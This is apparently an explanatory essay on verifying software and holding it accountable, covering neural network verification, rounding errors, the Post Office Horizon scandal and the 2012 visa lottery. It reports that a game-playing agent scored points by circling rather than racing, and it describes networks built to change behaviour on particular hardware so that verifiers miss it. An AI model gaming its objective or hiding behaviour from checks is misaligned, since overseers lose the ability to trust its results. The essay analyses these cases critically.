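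Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed for 35 of 36 networks. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and concluded that the property was wrong. A third property failed because one network's output differed from the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. The solver produced a counterexample in both cases, but people had to decide whether to change the network or the specification.

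### Splitting cases at each neuron

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is therefore either on or off. Once a solver fixes which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest value.

Suppose a tiny network takes one input x between 0 and 10. Neuron A computes max(0, x − 4), neuron B computes max(0, 6 − x), and the output is their sum. To prove that the output never exceeds 6, a solver can split the problem into four cases:

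| Neuron A | Neuron B | Possible inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 4 to 6 | 2 | 2 |
| on | off | 6 to 10 | x − 4 | 6 |
| off | on | 0 to 4 | 6 − x | 6 |
| off | off | none | – | – |

No case gives more than 6, so the property holds for every x in the range, including fractions. When A is off, x is at most 4, so B must be on and the solver can skip the last case.

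An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons and up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. The program Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that would violate the property, and lets some neurons temporarily have impossible values during the search. It repairs these values one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if five repairs don't settle it. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of all the others. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property.

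Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to avoid long searches for every network. A problem is in NP if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. Here a solution is an input that violates the property, and running the network once checks it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would lead to a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

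The proof shows how to turn a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a whole list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron is enough to check a condition:

```
y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))
```

The value of y is 0 if all three statements are false and 1 if any of them is true. The network uses 1 − q for a statement that a condition negates, and adds up the y values for all n conditions. Further neurons keep each input close to 0 or 1. The total can then reach n (or come very close to it) only if some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition, so anyone who could quickly verify all such networks could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

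This limit is milder than the one in Rice's theorem. A solver for ReLU networks can always reach an answer in principle, but it may take too long to be useful.

### What verifiers could do by 2025

Researchers compare their tools at VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose seventh edition was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which calculates bounds on the output and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. It "solves" a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample:

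| Network | Weights | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice within given input ranges | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region around a sentence's variants | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 129 of 200 |
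| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 125 of 200 |

In 2017, Reluplex took more than four and a half days to check one property on 41 ACAS Xu networks, and it ran out of time on another four. In 2025, three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Difficulty depends on a network's operations as well as its size. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer weights than VGG16, but their operations are harder to bound. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets and left out problems that CROWN, a simpler forerunner of its tool, could already verify, so the tools would probably do better on a typical selection. But even the largest network in the competition is small compared with language models, which have billions of weights.

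Some of the proofs were wrong. One set consists of 50 false properties, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT "proved" 12 of them and CORA "proved" 18. These false proofs earned points under the competition's strict rule, and counted as errors only when the organisers allowed a rounding tolerance of one millionth. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the set.

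A search by sampling can miss many counterexamples, as happened with the sentence classifiers. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and tries selected inputs, received credit for verifying 795 properties under the strict rule but only 413 under the tolerant rule, because other tools had produced counterexamples to the rest. Its developer describes its positive results as high-confidence but unsound, so they are not proofs. An auditor who sees only the word "verified" could easily miss this distinction.

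### Stable, fair and correct

Most of the image problems concern stability, which is easy to specify. A network is stable at an input x, within a distance δ, if changing each value of x by at most δ never changes the label. For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues proved stability for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. The definition refers only to the network's inputs and outputs, so checking stability doesn't require knowing the right label. If a network labels a photograph of a pedestrian as an empty road, a proof of stability at that photograph shows that the network also mislabels every copy within δ.

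Proving that a network recognises pedestrians requires defining the set of all images that show one. A developer who could do that precisely would have little need to train a network. Researchers have tried to approximate such a definition with a second network that generates the images. In one VNN-COMP problem set, a generator produces a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the tools must prove that another network estimates the distance correctly. Three tools solved all 21 problems. But the proofs cover only scenes that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that it can produce every real road scene.

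Before anyone can verify that a network is "fair to applicants", somebody has to choose among conflicting definitions of discrimination. An employer might require that changing only an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision. A verifier could check this by comparing two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in that field. This guarantee is useful, but it still allows the network to reject people for career breaks, which affect more women than men.

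A definition based on rejection rates would cover such indirect effects, but the rates depend on who applies. Verification tools such as FairSquare can prove fairness for a mathematically described population. Like a test result, the proof no longer applies if the real applicants differ from that description. If fairness means treating equally qualified people alike, the developers also need to know who is qualified, and employers usually want the network to help them determine that.

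### Rounding can undo a proof

Most proofs about networks treat the weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but computers round. In one common format, the following two sums give different results when the computer works from left to right and rounds down:

```
2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0
2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1
```

The first sum loses the extra 1 because the format has no room for it. A network adds up thousands of products, and graphics processors may add them in a different order on each run. The deployed network can therefore give a different output from the one in the proof, and its output can even vary between runs on the same input.

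*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier whose result is correct for a network computed in exact arithmetic can still be wrong about the deployed network, and that using more precise arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem. They also built networks that behave well in theory but change their behaviour in response to features of the machine they run on. Every verifier they tested failed to detect this.

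These networks were built with malicious intent, so the result matters most to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. In an honestly built network, rounding usually changes scores only slightly, which affects a decision only if two scores are nearly equal. This does happen, and the VNN-COMP organisers needed their tolerance because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another.

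Any such proof therefore assumes, without checking, that the deployed machine's arithmetic behaves as expected. One remedy is to use networks that calculate with whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places, so engineers can put a firm limit on the rounding error. A buyer can also ask which hardware and number format a proof assumes.

### Meeting the wrong objective

Training needs an objective that a computer can measure, and developers often have to use a substitute for what they want. Specification gaming occurs when a system does well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored higher than human players on average without finishing the race.

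A benefits office could have the same problem. Suppose it trains a system to minimise successful appeals, hoping for more accurate decisions. The system could achieve this by concentrating its doubtful refusals on people who seldom appeal, such as those who struggle to read official letters. A proof that the rate of successful appeals stays below 1% might be valid even though the office was refusing people who qualify. As with Robodebt, the software would meet a bad specification, but here nobody would have written the harmful rule.

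Programmers' tests can also be a faulty objective. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects, screened by human reviewers to remove unfair ones. An AI model receives a description of a problem and writes a change to the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

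That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the set. The audit concentrated on problems that models failed, so the proportion among the other 362 is probably lower. A test can reject correct code if, for example, it expects a function to have a name that the description never mentions. Developers who train a model to pass such tests reward it for guessing the test writer's choices. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. People had used the tests as the oracle for comparing models, and had overestimated how well the tests defined a correct solution.

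### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from networks to their effects on the world. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, and others proposed an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and others can check the proof.

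The ACAS Xu proofs show why a world model is needed. They cover the advice the system gives, but not what happens to an aircraft that follows it. Katz and colleagues hoped to prove that the advice prevents collisions by combining these proofs with another group's proofs about how aircraft move.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs describe a model, not the physical world. He argued that the most worrying threats from AI involve processes too complex to model in enough detail, such as those in living organisms. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are often unavailable. This resembles James Fetzer's 1988 argument that a proof cannot establish what a physical machine will do, but Dickson's objection is harder to answer because the proposal covers far more than one computer.

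Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models to build bridges and aircraft, and that a stated model is easier to criticise than an unstated one. How convincing this is depends on the subject. Physicists can predict an aircraft's path over the next minute quite well, but nobody has a comparable model of how a refused benefit will affect a family over the next year.

Later work on verification partly supports each side. At VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems about whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, so proofs that include a model of motion are feasible for small systems. Researchers are also developing verifiers that produce proofs others can check, and Kaulen and colleagues want the competition to require such proofs eventually. These would provide part of what Dalrymple and colleagues asked for, and would help expose false proofs like those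 of NeuralSAT and CORA.

But the drone in those 80 problems was itself a small neural network, trained to approximate how a real drone moves in two dimensions. As Dickson points out, a proof about the simulated drone applies to a real one only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. The findings of Szász and colleagues also support the sceptics, because they show that a proof can fail to describe even the computer that runs the network, and that computer is much simpler than the world around it.

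Dickson's objection is strongest against promises of safety in an open-ended world. It is weaker against a proof with a limited claim and a published model, because engineers can compare that model with what happens in use. To do so, they need accurate records of what the system did and must be willing to believe people who report that it went wrong.

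## Post Office Horizon: logs and the presumption that computers are reliable

Between 2000 and 2015 the Post Office, a British state-owned company, won convictions against more than 700 sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its branches. The usual charges were theft and false accounting, and the main evidence was usually a branch shortfall recorded by Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu ran for the Post Office. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office maintained that Horizon was "robust" until a group of sub-postmasters sued. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had often done so. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the convictions that still stood.

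Robodebt's software followed an unlawful rule, whereas Horizon's software sometimes failed to follow ordinary bookkeeping rules that nobody disputed. Sub-postmasters could have proved these failures only with records that Fujitsu and the Post Office held, and the law let the prosecution assume that the computer was working correctly.

### What Horizon recorded

Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash at a branch, and used these entries to work out how much cash the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and entered the total. Leaving out stamps and other stock, the calculation was:

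```
expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out
shortfall     = expected cash − cash counted
```

The Post Office treated a shortfall as money the sub-postmaster owed. Horizon had no option for disputing the figure, so a sub-postmaster who wanted to start the next accounting period had to pay or accept the debt. Some paid from their savings. Others entered a false cash total to make the accounts balance, which gave the Post Office grounds to charge them with false accounting.

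A theft, a counting mistake and a false entry by the software can all produce the same shortfall. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out how each entry got into the accounts.

### One delivery, four entries

The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) examined a fault that came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington, a village in Scotland. The sub-postmaster there also ran an outreach service, a part-time counter that received its cash from the main branch. The fault occurred as follows:

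1. The main branch recorded that it was sending £8,000 to the outreach service, and Horizon printed a barcode for the delivery.
2. At the outreach counter, the sub-postmaster scanned the barcode. Horizon recorded £8,000 as received and printed a receipt.
3. The delivery screen should then have closed. It stayed open because Horizon had earlier logged the user out automatically, which left a background procedure unfinished.
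4. The sub-postmaster pressed "Enter" again to get past the screen. Each press recorded another delivery of £8,000, until there were four.

```
cash received, according to Horizon:  4 × £8,000 = £32,000
cash actually received:               1 × £8,000 =  £8,000
shortfall:                                         £24,000
```

Horizon checked that the debits and credits in each transaction cancelled out, but this could not catch the fault because each entry was a valid record of an £8,000 delivery. Horizon lacked an invariant requiring it to accept each barcode only once, a gap much like the one in IronFleet's specification.

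Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 duplicated deliveries at 88 branches since 2010. The Post Office or the branches had already corrected 108 of them one at a time, but in five years nobody had traced them to a common fault. A sub-postmaster who didn't notice the duplicates would have seen only a large unexplained loss.

The judge found that Horizon's faults had caused false shortfalls many times, both in the original system and in Horizon Online, which replaced it in 2010. He called the original system "not remotely robust" and considered the first version of Horizon Online only slightly better. He thought the version that the Post Office introduced in 2017 was much better, but the prosecutions had ended by then.

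### What a log needs to serve as evidence

Horizon kept extensive logs, and Fujitsu copied the branches' transactions to a central archive. A log is fair evidence against someone only if it records the events that matter, nobody can change it unnoticed, and the accused can examine it. Horizon's logs fell short on all three requirements.

At Dalmellington, the four entries matched what the software had registered. But to find the cause, an investigator also needed the barcode of each delivery, the main branch's record of sending only one, and some record of what had happened on the screen. A list of transactions is enough to check the arithmetic, but finding a fault in the program requires a record of what the program did and whether a person or the computer started each step.

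Horizon sometimes recorded whether the system or a sub-postmaster had reversed a transaction, but the people judging the case did not see that information. In October 2012, after a communications failure at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, Horizon automatically reversed a customer's bill payment of £76.09. The data the Post Office normally used made it look as if the sub-postmaster had reversed the payment himself. The archive contained the correct explanation, but the standard extract that Fujitsu supplied for investigations did not make it clear. An investigator could therefore have used a genuine record to accuse him of pocketing the customer's money.

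For years the Post Office denied that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely. The High Court found that Fujitsu staff could change these records without the sub-postmaster's knowledge by inserting, editing, deleting or rebuilding transaction data. In the original system, they could make an inserted transaction look as if it came from the branch. In Horizon Online, some staff with special privileges could change the central database directly. Until July 2015, the log of these privileged users recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did in between.

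This finding does not mean that Fujitsu staff caused most of the shortfalls, and many of their interventions were attempts to repair faults. But the logs are too incomplete for anyone to reconstruct all the changes they made. The archive's safeguards protected data from tampering only after it was archived, so the archive would also preserve any false entry inserted before then.

Sub-postmasters could see far less than Fujitsu. They could print reports from their branch terminals, but detailed transaction records were available there for only 42 days, later 60. The Post Office could order extracts from the full archive, although its contract limited how many it got each year without paying extra. It did not routinely order them when a sub-postmaster disputed a shortfall. Fujitsu also kept a list of known errors, which would have shown sub-postmasters that other branches had similar problems.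 The Post Office at first resisted disclosing this list during the court case.

Pamela Stubbs, one of the sub-postmasters who sued, never saw the results of any investigation into her shortfalls. Neither did her member of parliament, although the Post Office had promised the MP a full investigation. An earlier judgment in the same litigation (*Post Office Group Litigation*, in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's evidence) concluded that the investigation seemed to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

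Another fault shows why access to the branch's own records was not enough. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) dates most cases of the "receipts and payments mismatch" bug to between August and October 2010. The bug could occur when a user closing a branch's accounts with a shortfall or surplus cancelled the step that dealt with the difference and then carried on. The difference disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the Post Office's central accounts. The sub-postmaster would think the accounts balanced, while the Post Office could still demand any shortfall.

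Staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met in 2010 to discuss how to handle the bug. One option was for Fujitsu to change the branches' figures, but according to the note of the meeting, this could raise questions about tampering. The note also listed the risk that news of the bug could reduce confidence in Horizon and help sub-postmasters who were disputing its data in court. That October, Seema Misra went on trial, accused of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her defence was that Horizon was unreliable, but the prosecution did not tell her about the bug. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

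### Section 69 and its repeal

When the Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999, the law of England and Wales still required proof that a computer was reliable before a criminal court could admit its output as evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the party relying on a statement in a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. It also had to show that "at all material times the computer was operating properly", or that any malfunction had not affected the document's accuracy.

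In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It considered the requirement burdensome and ineffective, especially for people who relied on records from someone else's computer. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for repeal in its response to the commission's consultation. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the change took effect in 2000, the year the Post Office began prosecuting people using Horizon's records.

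Since then, courts have applied a common-law presumption that computers work correctly. It resembles an older presumption about devices such as speedometers and traffic lights. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises it as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If the accused can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

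Sub-postmasters needed evidence of a possible fault before the Post Office had to prove that Horizon was reliable, but they could seldom get it because it was in Fujitsu's archive and error lists. A defendant can ask for disclosure, but has to persuade the prosecutor or the judge that the material is relevant. Someone who knows only that the cash doesn't match the computer's figure can't easily name the file that would explain it. Baroness Chakrabarti, a human rights lawyer and member of the House of Lords, told Parliament that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

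The barrister Paul Marshall, who represented some of the sub-postmasters, traces the problem to the Law Commission's false assumptions that users can see most computer errors and that most errors come from what users type. The mismatch bug contradicts the first assumption because it made a discrepancy disappear from the user's screen. The Dalmellington bug shows how misleading the second can be. The user did press "Enter" several times, but well-designed software would have ignored the extra presses.

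### Is the presumption worth keeping?

The best case for the presumption is that most computer evidence is routine and nobody doubts it. Courts rely on it in many driving cases, and a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents. If the prosecution had to call a software expert every time, trials would take longer and cost more, with little benefit when the defendant doesn't dispute the record. The *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which makes the procedural rules for criminal courts in England and Wales, refer to the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case.

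The government has also questioned how much the presumption contributed to the scandal. The Ministry of Justice press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It points out that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court, and that perjury is already a crime. Horizon's history partly supports this view. Long after section 69 was repealed, Fujitsu employees were still signing witness statements that closely followed its wording and declared that the system had been working properly, so the Post Office could probably have supplied a certificate if a court had required one.

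But the argument from routine cases relies on how often computers are right overall, and the cases that reach court are not typical. Suppose 12,000 branches each close their accounts once a month, which makes 144,000 sets of accounts a year. If the software creates a serious false shortfall in just one set in 10,000, it will create about 14 a year. The Post Office's 700 convictions over 15 years average about 47 a year. Investigators look for shortfalls and ignore accounts that balance, so a system that is right 99.99% of the time could still produce enough false shortfalls to account for almost a third of those convictions.

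In the 2019 trial, the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, used the number of known bugs and the number of branch accounts to calculate that bugs could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. The judge rejected this approach. The claimants were not a random sample of sub-postmasters, and an average over millions of accounts reveals little about a particular disputed account.

Several critics have proposed a compromise that would keep routine cases cheap. In 2021 Marshall and eight co-authors, including Bev Littlewood, who had studied rare failures with Strigini, published a plan for disclosure in two stages:

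- In the first stage, the party relying on the computer would hand over documents that any well-run organisation should already have. These include lists of known errors, security standards, audit reports, and records of how it handles faults and changes to the software.
- If these documents reveal relevant problems, or if the organisation can't produce them, it would have to prove in the second stage that the faults did not affect the evidence.

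This is better than bringing back section 69 unchanged, because the accused would receive documents to examine instead of a general assurance, and would not have to guess which files exist. But a list of known errors omits any that nobody has recognised. A sub-postmaster on trial in 2012 would not have found the Dalmellington fault on such a list, although it had already affected dozens of branches. To detect it, the defence would have needed the branch's full transaction data and an expert who thought to search for repeated barcodes. Courts would therefore still have to order access to the underlying logs when a defendant disputes a particular figure.

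Newer software raises a problem that neither section 69 nor the presumption addresses. A facial recognition system can work as designed and still identify the wrong person, because its output is only a probable match. Researchers at PROBabLE Futures, a British project on AI in criminal justice, consider both rules outdated for this reason and want the prosecution to bear the burden of showing that such evidence is reliable.

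### A consultation without a response

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It asked whether the presumption was still suitable, how hard it was to rebut, and which kinds of evidence a reform should cover. The ministry preferred to include evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs, and to exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

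The last example shows how hard it is to draw the line. A breathalyser's software calculates a reading from a sensor's signal, and that software could be wrong. There may still be good practical reasons to treat such readings differently. The devices are standardised, so they can be tested in advance, and the police use them so often that proving each reading reliable could be expensive.

Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law in 2026 through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69, then withdrew the amendment. In March she proposed a more flexible version, which would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. For other computer evidence, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This version would have answered much of the objection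 about cost.

Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, supported Chakrabarti's amendment with examples that the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. According to Hansard, he said that criminal justice in these countries had not "ground to a halt". Levitt preferred to deal with the problem through court rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment again. Arbuthnot accepted this for the time being but complained that it left the presumption that computers are reliable in place.

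On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The drafts aim to make parties comply with existing conditions in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. When a computer's output depends on information that a person supplied, one of these conditions requires proof that the information was accurate. That would help if a clerk had typed in a wrong amount, but not if the software had duplicated a correct one.

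The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force on 5 October, do not change the part of the rules on hearsay, where the drafts belong. In September the Ministry of Justice was still promising to publish a summary of the responses to its call for evidence "in due course". As of early October 2026, it has not done so, and courts in England and Wales still presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

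### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union instead regulates what some systems must record before any dispute arises. Article 12 of its AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that they automatically log events throughout their lifetime. These systems include many that decide on job applications, public benefits or credit. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

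For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, the Act requires the log to contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. For most systems, the Act does not list the exact events to record.

Both the developer and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Six months could be too short for disputes like those over Horizon or Robodebt, where people had to explain figures from years earlier. An organisation that expects such disputes should keep its logs at least until the time limits for appeals and prosecutions have passed, although data protection law may restrict how long it can store personal data.

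These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force in July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

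Even then, the Act would probably not cover a system like Horizon. Its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, as accounting programs usually do. Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside it for the same reason. The duty to keep logs therefore depends on whether the software counts as AI, although a person facing a false debt needs the records just as much when the program is simple.

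Where the Act does apply, regulators can demand the logs, but the Act gives the person affected no general right to them. That person can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the main reasons for the decision and the system's role in it. This helps people understand a refusal, but it is less useful if they suspect a fault, because the organisation writes the explanation and may not know about the fault.

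The Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter them. Fujitsu's privileged users were authorised insiders, and Article 12 does not require logs that would reveal changes by insiders. Cryptography can make such changes detectable, provided someone outside the organisation holds a fingerprint of the original record.

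## The 2012 visa lottery and records that prove what a program did

Besides protecting a log, such a fingerprint can help an organisation prove which program it ran, on what data and with what result, even if the program and the data stay secret. Kroll and colleagues worked out how to do this for the US diversity visa lottery, which had failed in 2011 because a program that should have shuffled the entries left them in order.

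### A shuffle that never happened

Congress created the diversity visa to encourage immigration from countries that had sent few people to the United States. About 50,000 of these permanent residence visas ("green cards") are available each year. The State Department holds a lottery to choose who may apply for one, and it selects about 100,000 people because some winners drop out or fail later checks. For the 2012 lottery, it received almost 15 million entries between 5 October and 3 November 2010.

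The D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), an appeal court judgment about the failure, sets out the three steps that the regulations required:

1. Each entry receives a number in a sequence for its region of the world, largely in order of arrival.
2. A computer puts each region's numbers in random order.
3. The department takes as many entries as it needs from the top of each region's list.

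The department used a new program for the shuffle, but in the judges' words, "it didn't randomize". The program took entries in the order in which they were stored on the hard drives, which was nearly the order of arrival, so 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days. When entries arrived very quickly, the database sometimes left a gap on the drive and later filled it with a newer entry. The other 2% of winners were people whose entries filled the early gaps.

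The department posted the results on 1 May 2011. Entrants complained that almost all the winners had applied on 5 or 6 October, the first two days of entry. The department closed the website on 5 May, after about 22,000 winners had seen their results. Horn Affairs (2011) quotes a department official who said that more than 90% of the winners had applied on those two days and blamed a programming error. The department declared the results void and in July held a second draw from the original entries.

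Winners of the first draw sued to keep their places. The district judge called the error "a blunder of enormous proportions", according to Courthouse News Service's *Class Case Over Green Card Lottery Dismissed*, but dismissed the case because the selection had not been random. The appeal court agreed and added that honouring the first draw would be at least as unfair to the people who had won the second.

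### Tests that almost any draw would pass

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) names inadequate testing as the main cause. The testers checked only that the program used the right limit for each region and drew the right total number of winners, so a program that picked people in alphabetical order could have passed both tests.

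One contractor wrote the program, tested it and put it into operation. The department had its own independent verification team but did not involve it. Another contractor had run the lottery successfully for years with a commercial statistics package, and was preparing to do so again because nobody had told it about the replacement. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that the inspector general gave no reason for abandoning the old package.

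Random programs are hard to test because they lack the usual kind of oracle. Nobody can work out who should win a lottery the way a caseworker can work out who should receive a heating allowance. Testers have to check a statistic instead. For example, they could number 15 million invented entries in order of arrival, draw 100,000 winners and average the winning numbers. A fair draw would almost always give an average within 50,000 of 7.5 million. A program that took the first 100,000 entries would give an average of about 50,000.

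The real results were just as lopsided, with 98,000 winners from the first two days. If entries had arrived evenly over the 30 days, a fair draw would have taken about 6,700 winners from those two days, with a standard deviation of about 80. Even if half of all entrants had applied on those days, the expected number would have been 50,000. Entrants could see the problem by comparing dates, without access to the program.

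They would have missed a smaller fault. Suppose a group submits 1% of the entries. In a fair draw it can expect 1,000 of the 100,000 places, and the standard deviation is

```
√(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31
```

If a fault makes each member 3% more likely to win, the group can expect 1,030 places instead of 1,000. A fair draw would give it at least that many about one time in six, so the result would not prove a fault. Someone who already suspected that the draw favored this group and collected ten years of results would find about 300 extra winners, roughly three times the standard deviation. But in a comparison of 400 groups, about one would show a gap that large in either direction by chance.

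Errors that affect small groups are even harder to detect. The State Department's *Diversity Visa Program, DV 2010-2012* lists fewer than 300 entries from Brunei for 2012. At the average odds of about 1 in 150, Brunei could expect one or two winners. If a fault excluded the country, it would have none, but an honest draw would also produce that result fairly often. An insider who added one friend to the list of winners would leave no statistical trace.

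### What published code leaves open

Publishing the lottery's source code would not fully solve this. It would have helped in 2011, since a competent reader might well have noticed that the program never shuffled anything. But if the code is correct and takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, every run gives different winners, and nobody can repeat the run that produced the official list. As Kroll and colleagues point out, an observer cannot tell from the code whether the announced winners came from a single fair run or from one that somebody picked out of many.

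An official could easily rerun the published program, unchanged, until a friend wins, and keep that result. At odds of 1 in 150, this would take about 150 runs on average, or 25 minutes if each run takes ten seconds. Getting two friends into the same list would take about two and a half days.

Kroll and colleagues believe that the department's program relied on the operating system in this way, although the State Department Office of Inspector General does not mention this in the report they cite. The failed 2011 draw was nonetheless repeatable, because the program had used no random numbers. Anyone with the hard drives could have produced the same 100,000 names again.

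Disclosure has other limits. To check a draw using its source code, outsiders would also need the entries, and many entrants want to keep their applications private. Some people suspect that winners secretly helped the US government, so publishing their names could expose them to reprisals. The department could publish a random-looking identifier for each entrant instead, but then it could decide after the draw who each winning identifier belonged to. In other cases the rule itself has to stay secret. If a tax authority published exactly what triggers an audit, tax evaders would avoid those triggers.

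Even after experts have examined a program, the organisation may run a different one. Many parts of the United States require voting machines to use certified software, but officials have often installed newer, uncertified versions to add features or fix bugs.

### Procedural regularity

What an entrant wants to know is whether the department treated her entry like everyone else's. Kroll and colleagues call the relevant property procedural regularity: the decision-maker fixed a rule in advance and applied it in the same way to everyone. They divide it into four requirements:

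- The same rule produced every decision.
- The decision-maker settled and recorded the rule before knowing whom it would affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs for a case can reproduce the decision.
- If the rule uses random values, no interested party controls them.

The requirement to record the rule early prevents an abuse that equal treatment alone allows. A corrupt tax official could choose a victim, guess what is in her tax return, and then write an audit rule that those details would trigger. The rule would apply to everyone but be designed to target her. American courts have long had a similar concern. In 1894 the Supreme Court held that a woman had received due process because the laws that decided her rights were general and not designed to affect her individually.

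Inspecting finished software cannot guarantee all this, partly because of undecidability and partly because the missing facts concern what people did with the software. Kroll and colleagues therefore want designers to build systems that produce the evidence as they run. Their design combines sealed records, a public source of randomness and a type of proof that reveals only that a claim is true.

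### Sealing the program and the entries

A cryptographic commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. It relies on a function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. To commit to a document, an agency adds a long random key and publishes the fingerprint of the two together:

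```
commitment = fingerprint(document and key)
```

The agency keeps the document and the key. If it later reveals them, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. The agency cannot substitute another document, because the fingerprint would be different. Until the agency reveals them, outsiders learn nothing about the document's contents. If the fingerprint did not depend on a key, a suspicious neighbour could write out Ana's likely lottery entry, compute its fingerprint and look for a match.

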